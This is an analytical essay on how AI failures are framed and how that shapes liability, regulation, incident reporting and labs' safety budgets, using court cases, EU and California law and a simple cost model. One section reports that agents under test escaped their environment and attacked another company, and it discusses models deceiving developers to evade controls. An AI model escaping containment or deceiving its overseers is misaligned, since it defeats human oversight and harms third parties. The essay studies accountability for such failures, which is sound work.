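| Argument | Does AB 316 allow it? | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shop or lab: "The agent deleted the account on its own." | No | It has no force |
| Shop: "We couldn't have foreseen this." | Yes | Weak, because of the three complaints |
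| Lab: "One wrongful deletion in 10,000 conversations was a reasonable rate." | Yes | Uncertain; it depends on how often people make this mistake and what a safer design would have cost |
| Lab: "The shop gave the agent the delete command and no confirmation step." | Yes | Strong, though the lab had not made its test result prominent |
| Shop: "The lab hid its test result deep in the documentation." | Yes | Fairly strong until the first complaint arrived |
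| Shop or lab: "Our contract limits what we owe." | Yes | Uncertain; it depends on the wording and on consumer law |

After hearing these arguments, a Californian jury could divide the fault between the shop and the lab, and assign some to the customer if her request was careless. It presumably could not assign any to the agent, because AB 316 refers to the fault of a "person or entity" and a program is neither. The jury would therefore have to divide all of the fault among people and organisations, unlike participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, who could blame the AI itself.

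The contract argument could matter more than the autonomy defence did. AB 316 does not address ownership without liability, one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. Because the lab's contract excludes any payment, the shop may have to pay the whole cost of a failure that the lab helped to cause. Baker Botts advises companies that buy AI tools to review these terms.

AB 316 stops a company from using its AI's independence to excuse its own carelessness, but it does not make anyone pay for harm that reasonable care could not have prevented. If both companies had taken every sensible precaution and the agent had still merged the customer's account with an empty duplicate, she would probably lose her negligence claim because neither company had been careless. AB 316 would not help her, because the companies could make that argument without claiming that the AI acted alone.

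### UnitedHealth says people decided

In the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the nH Predict algorithm, the claim that a machine made the decisions comes from the families suing, not the company. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let them continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. Those contracts promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, so the company broke that promise if an algorithm made them instead. UnitedHealth therefore has a strong reason to emphasise the people involved, and banning defendants from arguing that an AI acted alone would not affect the company.

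UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates how long a patient is likely to stay in a skilled nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. According to UnitedHealth, only these physicians deny coverage, and they do so "without relying on nH Predict".

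Even if this is accurate, the tool may influence denials. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient's stay should continue. A short predicted stay could therefore lead to an early review, and a physician might then deny further care without looking at the prediction. UnitedHealth's account also doesn't show whether physicians have enough time to assess each case properly.

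The 90 percent error rate that the families allege, their most quoted figure, needs similar caution. It comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so the figure does not measure how often UnitedHealth's denials overall were wrong. It has nevertheless spread as though a court had confirmed it. In September, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explained that viral "BREAKING" posts about the algorithm were describing a lawsuit from 2023.

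UnitedHealth tried to keep the early part of the case narrow. In August 2025 it asked the court to begin with one question, whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in denying care to the people named in the lawsuit. The court refused. In March 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the court told UnitedHealth to hand over records on much of the decision chain:

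- how nH Predict was designed, approved and used, and who worked on it
- what savings on this kind of care UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, the company that runs the tool
- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and physicians
- what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board found about the tool, and who sat on the board
- what government investigators had asked about the company's use of AI in these decisions

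The court allowed UnitedHealth to withhold the tool's source code, data and underlying medical guidelines, along with the company's general financial results. The families will still learn a good deal about what people at the company wanted from nH Predict, but they may have difficulty testing how well it works.

The order also cites a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but naviHealth began managing this care when the tool was introduced, so new staff, training or targets could also explain the increase. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

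The answer is still some way off. The families have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). The families also want to recover part of the premiums they paid. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator.

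Killoran and Park observe that courts ask which people made which decisions and what obligations they had, not whether an AI is responsible. The nH Predict case broadly supports this, though the court must also determine whether the algorithm made the decisions, because UnitedHealth promised its customers that people would make them.

### A jury divides the fault between Tesla and a driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla blamed the driver for a fatal crash, and the jury partly agreed. One evening in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car drove through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her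 boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. It did not claim that Autopilot had acted alone. McGee accepted blame but testified that he had expected the car to brake for obstacles. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. They criticised Tesla for monitoring drivers' attention poorly, letting them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and marketing it in a way that encouraged too much trust.

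In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla contends that a pretrial agreement limits that total to about $172 million.

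McGee, like Vasquez, looked away from the road while relying on software. Prosecutors in Arizona charged only Vasquez, but a civil jury could blame the driver for most of the harm and still hold the company liable for how it designed and sold the system.

Tesla failed to produce important data from the crash, and the claimants' expert later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla called this a mistake and denied hiding anything. Without the data, the jury would have known less about what the car detected before the crash, and it would have been easier to blame everything on McGee.

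The Benavides verdict alone does not establish a trend, and Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to take the case to a federal appeals court. AB 316 would not have changed Tesla's defence even if the crash had happened in California, because the law still lets a company blame a driver.

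### Different rules in Europe and Texas

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help than AB 316 does. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

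The directive also requires courts, when deciding whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Its preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under the directive, the manufacturer in Matthias's lift example could not avoid liability simply by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings.

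A court can also order a company to disclose relevant records, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them once the claimant has shown that they are likely. The company may then try to prove otherwise.

Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence resembles the argument for a responsibility gap, but it would not help the lab, whose own tests had revealed the wrongful deletions.

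Even so, the directive might not help the shop's customer much. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as her £140 in credit. Her order history might qualify as lost data, unless a court considered it the shop's business record.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. A claimant would have had to show that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, that this had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had caused the harm. A court could then have presumed that the company's fault led to the output, unless the company proved otherwise. That link is the hardest to prove when a model is opaque, and it is the one a company disputes when it claims the AI acted alone. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would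 withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year. Claims outside product liability therefore still depend on each country's rules about fault.

Texas has taken a very different approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as AB 316, concentrates on intentional misconduct, as Baker Botts notes. For example, it prohibits companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Biased results alone are not enough to prove that a company intended to discriminate.

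Under a law like this, "nobody decided this" can be a complete defense. The shop never intended its agent to delete the wrong accounts, so a similar rule against harmful agents would not apply to it, however many complaints it had ignored. Injured Texans can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, but only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem.

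## What regulators ask for after a failure

Courts mostly decide who pays for past harm. A regulator can also make a company change how it works, and the changes it demands may depend on what it believes went wrong. Under Entman's definition of framing, a writer can suggest a remedy as well as name a cause. The remedies for the invented shop's deleted account could differ a great deal depending on the cause named.

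| Cause the regulator accepts | Remedy it suggests | What the shop or the lab might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A malfunction | Technical standards | Add a confirmation step before every deletion |
| An operator's error | Training and supervision | Retrain the engineer who set the permissions and have a colleague check her work |
| A company's decision | Penalties or disclosure | Pay a fine for ignoring three complaints, or publish the lab's test result |
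| A dangerous autonomous model | Testing before release | Let an outside body test the lab's next model before anyone can buy it |

If this link between cause and remedy is real, a company has much to gain by persuading a regulator that its system malfunctioned, since a confirmation step usually costs less than a fine. But the link may not hold. Legislators write a regulator's powers before the failure happens, so the law may determine what the regulator asks and what it can order, however the company or the newspapers describe the failure. A regulator can also combine remedies, for example by fining the shop and requiring the confirmation step.

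### Grok's images in London, Brussels and Sacramento

In early January 2026, while news organisations were quoting the "apology" that a user had told Grok to write, regulators were writing to the companies. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain how it was protecting British users, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of people seeing illegal content, taken appropriate steps to prevent this, removed such content quickly and kept children away from pornography. It would also examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. This last question comes close to asking about a decision, because somebody at X chose to give users a chatbot that edits photographs, with or without an up-to-date assessment. Ofcom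 can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site.

The EU asked similar questions. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. It also wanted to know whether X had sent it a special risk report, which the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required before X deployed any function with a critical effect on those risks.

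In a letter announced in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop creating sexually explicit images of children and of people who had not consented, and to stop helping others create them. He gave xAI five days to confirm what steps it was taking. He did not ask who had approved anything, although the announcement criticised one decision, xAI's use of Grok's "spicy mode" in its marketing. Demanding an end to the images before asking how they came about makes sense when users are producing more of them every day.

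All three authorities therefore held companies answerable rather than Grok. Headlines about the chatbot's apology don't seem to have misled them. The laws they enforce probably explain much of this, because the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act impose duties on platforms and have no category for a chatbot's misconduct. The laws also influenced which company had to answer. Ofcom opened its investigation into X, the platform, while it was still working out whether it had grounds to investigate xAI, which built Grok.

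The results so far have been mostly technical. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed this and kept investigating. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Ofcom found that users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X, and X changed its systems. In October Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law.

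Regulators also made rules for companies with no connection to Grok. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, part of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, took effect in December. If the hypothesis is right, a regulator that blames a company's conduct should seek penalties or disclosure. Britain and the EU may still impose penalties on X, but they have also acted against the technology.

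Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, doubts that Europe needed the new ban. Vergnolle points out that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on the platform as a "low risk item". After studying how Grok and X fit together, Vergnolle concluded that the reports should have covered all three of Grok's variants, because each is either part of X or a related system.

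Even a thorough annual report might have missed the image-editing feature, because it became available to all users only in December 2025. That is a good reason to require a special report before a launch. But the annual reports show a weakness in this kind of regulation, since X largely decided for itself which products to assess. When a company omits a product, the regulator has no written judgement to criticise later.

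Two American states have since brought cases about company decisions. Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to bring a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

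SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's company SpaceX, did not blame the AI either. It said that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse Grok, that it had promptly tightened its protections, and that people who try to create such material should face prosecution. Virginia blames the companies and is suing them, while SpaceXSI blames users and wants them prosecuted. Each remedy matches the stated cause, which fits the hypothesis, but each side may have chosen its remedy first and then named a cause to suit it.

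### Meta's approved "errors"

Regulators had to infer most of what xAI's staff had decided, but they could read some of what Meta's staff had decided. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included engaging a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

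Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous" and inconsistent with Meta's policies. A company can approve a rule by mistake, but "erroneous" can also describe a coding error, and these passages had passed through several departments. If Reuters had found only a flirtatious conversation and no document, Meta could have said the chatbot had strayed from its rules, and outsiders would have had trouble disproving that.

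The leak affected what politicians asked. Within a day Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and demanded to know who had approved the rules and how long they had been in force. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots and how they developed and approved the chatbots' characters.

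Hawley's questions are better evidence for the hypothesis than the FTC's orders, because he asked about approval in response to proof that it had been given. The FTC also sent orders to companies whose internal rules had not leaked, such as Snap and Alphabet, so it may have planned to ask about these decisions anyway. Public worry about children and chatbots was already high. The leaked document probably did more to make the questions to Meta specific than to prompt regulatory action in general.

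### A "rogue" agent in court

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. This incident is the best test of the hypothesis so far because people described it in such different ways. Headlines collected by the AI Incident Database include "AI agent went rogue and hacked startup by itself" and several others that refer to a "rogue" agent. These are clear examples of automated framing. Under the hypothesis, regulators who accepted this framing would have concluded that the model was dangerous and demanded testing before release.

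Requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release would not have addressed the problem, because the attack happened during such a test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had switched off safeguards that it uses in public products. A law that only required testing would have required more tests like this one. It is more useful to ask how securely the developer runs these tests and who monitors them.

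California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment.

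The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI has told the state that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. The state says OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on any of this. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July with less information, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to break out and attack another company.

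These positions conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI may not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it may still have had good reason to foresee that agents trained in hacking might escape a weak enclosure. As with the shop's agent, the broader description of what could go wrong is the useful one.

California is seeking penalties, as the hypothesis predicts when a failure is treated as a company's decision. But it also wants an injunction and "abatement", a court order to remove a continuing danger to the public. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) put the court-ordered changes in its headline. Such an order could well include technical standards for test environments, so blaming the company may lead to more than punishment. The attorney general also had little choice about whom to blame, since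 the state can sue OpenAI but not an AI agent.

In these cases, describing the failures as automated did not stop authorities from asking about the companies. The description could matter more at an earlier stage, when a regulator has only the company's account and must decide whether to investigate. Legal reporting requirements are important at that stage.

### What an incident report has to contain

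California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text of the law, as CounselStack reproduces it, lists four things for the report:

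- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

No item in the list covers who decided what. "Our agent deleted an account after misreading a request" is a short and plain statement, and the invented lab could submit it without mentioning its ten failed tests. The lab would not have to report the deletion, though, because the harm is far too small. The item about internal use comes closest to covering a company's choice, since it distinguishes models that a developer runs itself from models that customers run.

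Even the definition of an incident partly describes the model as the actor. Three of the four categories that Arnold and Llerena describe require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To decide whether to report such a case, a developer has to judge whether its model was being deceptive, but not whether its own staff had been careless.

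These definitions did not cover OpenAI's escape. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed it anyway, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company then asked for a stricter law. This does not fit well with the view that labs describe failures as automated simply to avoid regulation. OpenAI may have wanted rules that bind its competitors too, or it may have expected tighter rules anyway.

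SB 53 is also evidence against the idea that fear of dangerous models leads to compulsory testing. Legislators passed it out of concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) notes that the legislators had dropped several testing and safety requirements from the bill, which was a pared-down version of one Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. Politics shaped the bill's requirements at least as much as concern about the risks did.

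Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care, to report incidents that lead to death, serious damage to health, serious harm to property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers must normally report once they establish a causal link between their *system* and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Agence Europe's *European Commission offers reporting template to AI providers for serious incidents* described the Commission's draft form as a way to report "malfunctions".

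The form has five sections, beginning with administrative information, data on the system and details of the incident, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. As in California, the provider does not have to name the people who approved the system or explain why they did. But Article 73 goes further than SB 53 in what it requires after the report. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Without that rule, the shop's order to "work on a fix" could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

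Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, this should include the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and any failure of safeguards. These details focus the report much more directly on the company's own conduct, although a developer could still write that a safeguard failed without saying who had weakened it.

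| Report | What the company must describe | Must it state who decided what? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The date, the reason for reporting, a brief account and any link to internal use | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The system and the incident, followed by an investigation and corrective action | No, though the investigation may reveal it |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The chain of events, root cause, failed safeguards and corrective measures | Not by name, but it must cover some of the company's own failures |

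Under the same code, the EU also asks before any incident who is responsible for risks. A developer's safety framework must state who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to allocate these four responsibilities and says the people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official with this document and an incident report could work out whom to question. If the lab in the invented case had named an owner for the risk of wrongful deletion, nobody would have to guess who accepted a rate of ten in 100,000.

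One reason to keep the initial report brief is that a company may not know within 15 days why its model misbehaved. Another is that staff may be slower to raise the alarm if they expect their names in a government file. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, a fuller report once the emergency is over, and power for the authorities to investigate. Among other things, they want the fuller report to cover when the company detected the problem, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether its test environment was secure. An answer about similar incidents would have had to include both the shop's three complaints and the earlier escapes that California alleges at OpenAI.

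Hardly anyone outside government will read the Californian reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027. Secrecy may encourage frank reporting, but journalists and the public will have to rely on what the company chooses to say. The European reports have had little time to prove useful. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, notes that the EU has delayed its main rules for high-risk systems by sixteen months.

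### Questions that a company cannot choose

The FTC has begun asking for much more than a completed form. In mid-October it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

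The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a lot will depend on whether the companies' conduct matched what they had told customers. To answer a charge of deception, a lab that had promised constant monitoring would have to show that somebody had been monitoring. Explaining that its agent behaved unpredictably would not be enough. Testimony also lets investigators ask the follow-up questions that OpenAI avoided when it published its own fairly candid account of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

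Regulators' legal powers to demand information do not guarantee that they will get it. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The FTC has not announced any findings from its inquiry, which Anthropic has said could lead to significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models. If it leads to design changes, an investigation of company conduct would again end partly in a technical remedy.

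### Evaluators inside the labs

Investigators issue a subpoena after something has gone wrong, and they have to know roughly what to request. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outsiders access before a failure occurs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

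OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Can the lab block a report? | No | The assessors publish independently |
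| What can the lab remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can the lab ask for a delay? | Not among the limits it announced | Yes |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Such access could reveal parts of a decision chain that companies' statements tend to omit. An evaluator who could read OpenAI's internal discussion of the GPT-4o update and talk to the expert testers might find out who overruled the testers. Evaluators can also learn about escapes that harmed nobody, which SB 53 mostly does not cover, and compare a lab's written rules with what its staff do. In the OpenAI lawsuit, California alleges that the company failed to follow its own policies.

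An independent evaluator might also clear a lab. If the evaluator read the test results and staff messages from the months before the failure and found no warning, the lab's claim that nobody could have foreseen it would be far more credible.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its practices and punish it if it refuses. METR can publish its findings, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a launch. In Bovens's terms, it can question the company and pass judgement, but others have to impose any consequences. The labs also entered these arrangements voluntarily, so an evaluator that wants them to continue has some reason to be tactful.

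A lab has legitimate reasons to redact security details and trade secrets, but in a short report the redacted test result may be what shows what managers knew. A delay could also keep the findings from customers until after they had adopted the model. Readers could judge these limits better if evaluators always stated what kind of information the lab had removed and how long it had asked them to wait.

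Finally, these evaluators see only the developer's part of the chain. METR's staff might find the invented lab's test result, but they would have no access to the shop's complaint log.

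## How blame and liability change what labs spend on safety

Evaluators and regulators can tell a lab what it did wrong, but the lab's managers usually decide how much to spend on preventing the next failure. Economists who study accident law have used a simple model to analyse this kind of decision since the 1970s. The model helps show where describing a failure as automated could affect the decision, and how strong the effect would have to be to change it.

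### The arithmetic of taking care

Suppose a firm spends an amount c on safety. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(c). An accident would do harm worth H, and a share s of that harm would come back to the firm through lost sales, damages, fines and similar costs. The firm chooses c to make this total as small as possible:

c + s × p(c) × H

If s is 1, the firm bears the whole harm, and the cheapest choice for the firm is also the cheapest for society. If s is lower, the firm ignores part of the harm and spends too little. (Punitive damages can push s above 1, as they would for Tesla if the *Benavides* verdict stands.)

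Suppose a lab sees a 10 percent chance that a new model will cause $100 million of harm, and that $3 million of tests would cut the chance to 4 percent. The tests would reduce the expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. They would save the lab money only if it had to pay for more than half of the harm.

| Share of the harm that comes back (s) | Expected cost without the tests | Expected cost with the tests | Cheaper choice for the lab | Best budget if the lab can buy any amount of testing |
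|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | Test | $3.7 million |
| 0.7 | $7.0 million | $5.8 million | Test | $2.5 million |
| 0.5 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | No difference | $1.4 million |
| 0.3 | $3.0 million | $4.2 million | Skip the tests | Nothing |

The last column is based on the assumptions that each extra dollar of testing removes the same proportion of the remaining risk and that a 4 percent risk remains after $3 million of testing.

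If the lab persuaded everyone that its model had acted alone, and s fell from 0.7 to 0.3, skipping the tests would leave the lab $1.2 million better off and raise everyone else's expected losses by $4.2 million. A weaker excuse might not change the lab's decision. If s fell only to 0.6, the $3 million package would still be worth buying, although a lab that could buy any amount would cut its budget from $2.5 million to $2.0 million.

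Managers set a safety budget before anything has gone wrong, so the budget depends on how much blame and liability they expect a failure to bring. A press statement after one failure affects later budgets only if managers, at that lab or at a rival, learn from it that such statements reduce blame or liability.

Testing can also cost a lab sales by delaying a release. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its planned IPO that it might hold back a model for further testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position. If waiting for the results cost the lab in the example another $2 million in lost sales, testing would pay only if s exceeded 0.83, and a lab at 0.7 would skip it. Pressure from a faster competitor can therefore discourage testing as much as a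 successful excuse can.

Anthropic could easily afford tests on this scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its available funds at $131 billion and thought the company was understating its willingness to pay real costs for safety. Mowshowitz also read the filing as a sign that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow its development unless the whole industry did, as one would expect if delay is the largest part of c.

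### Who sends the bill

The share s is the sum of different people's reactions. The figures below are invented and add up to the 0.7 in the example.

| Who reacts | How the harm comes back to the lab | Invented contribution to s |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They leave, or insist on stricter contracts | 0.25 |
| Courts | They award damages, and the lab pays lawyers | 0.25 |
| Regulators | They impose fines or costly changes | 0.10 |
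| Insurers | They raise premiums or refuse cover | 0.05 |
| Staff | They resign, or turn down job offers | 0.05 |

An explanation would lower s to 0.3 only if it persuaded most of these people. If it halved the customers' reaction and affected nobody else, s would be 0.575 and the tests would still be worth their cost. Courts are hard to persuade this way, and California's AB 316 has ruled out the most direct form of the excuse, the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

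Employees may be the hardest people to persuade that a model was to blame for a failure, since some of them watched the decisions being made. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, one of its researchers quit and warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". That complaint is about the labs' conduct, so a statement about what a model did on its own would not answer it.

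Much of the harm is never counted when anyone calculates s. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had little to tell the public about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus covering those risks. The omission is understandable, since a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it matches the division in the formula, in which investors have reason to care about s × H and other people bear the rest.

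### Customers forgive a simple algorithm

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments that directly test the customers' part of s. Participants read about or experienced a company's mistake and learned that either an algorithm or a person had caused it. They were generally more lenient toward the company when an algorithm had caused the mistake.

In one experiment, 157 American adults read about an electronics retailer's Covid-19 fundraising advertisement, which had a headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus". Some read that computer algorithms had designed the advertisement, and others read that managers had. Participants could then donate part of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Those who read about algorithms gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents among those who read about managers.

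In another study, a website's bad financial advice had cost poor young couples money. Participants who thought an algorithm was to blame offered the site an average of 3.2 career tips of their own, compared with 2.5 from other participants. In a third study, a fault interrupted an online task, and people were more willing to repeat the task if they believed an algorithm had failed.

Srinivasan and Abi propose that people judge the brand less harshly because they think an algorithm has less *agency*, the capacity to intend and to act, and so hold it less responsible. They tested this with 251 people who read about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles. Participants attributed less agency and responsibility to an algorithm than to employees, and they rated the brand 0.42 points higher when the algorithm was at fault. But the proposed path from agency through responsibility to the brand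 rating accounted for only about 0.13 points of that difference, so other factors must also have contributed.

In the Fiat Chrysler experiment, people blamed the algorithm less than they would have blamed an employee, and the company still benefited. This differs from what critics of automated framing usually fear, which is that people will blame the algorithm instead of the company. One possible reason the company benefited is that an employee's mistake is clearly the company's own, whereas the stories mentioned nobody who had chosen, tested or supervised the algorithm.

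The remaining four experiments looked for conditions in which the company would lose this advantage. Higher scores mean a better opinion of the brand.

| Failure | Ordinary algorithm | People | Algorithm with a more human feature | People in the same situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An investment firm loses its clients' money | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.74 (a program called Charles) | Not tested |
| Twitter shows users offensive posts | 4.76 | 4.20 | 4.21 (machine learning) | Not tested |
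| A university wrongly rejects Asian American applicants | 4.46 (misusing test scores) | 3.99 | 3.76 (judging personality) | 4.28 |
| A fashion retailer sends expensive clothes that don't suit customers | 3.82 (choosing alone) | 3.37 | 3.41 (choosing with the customer) | 3.48 |

In three of the four cases, the added feature left the company no better off than if its employees had made the mistake. The university did significantly worse when its algorithm judged applicants' personalities than when people judged them.

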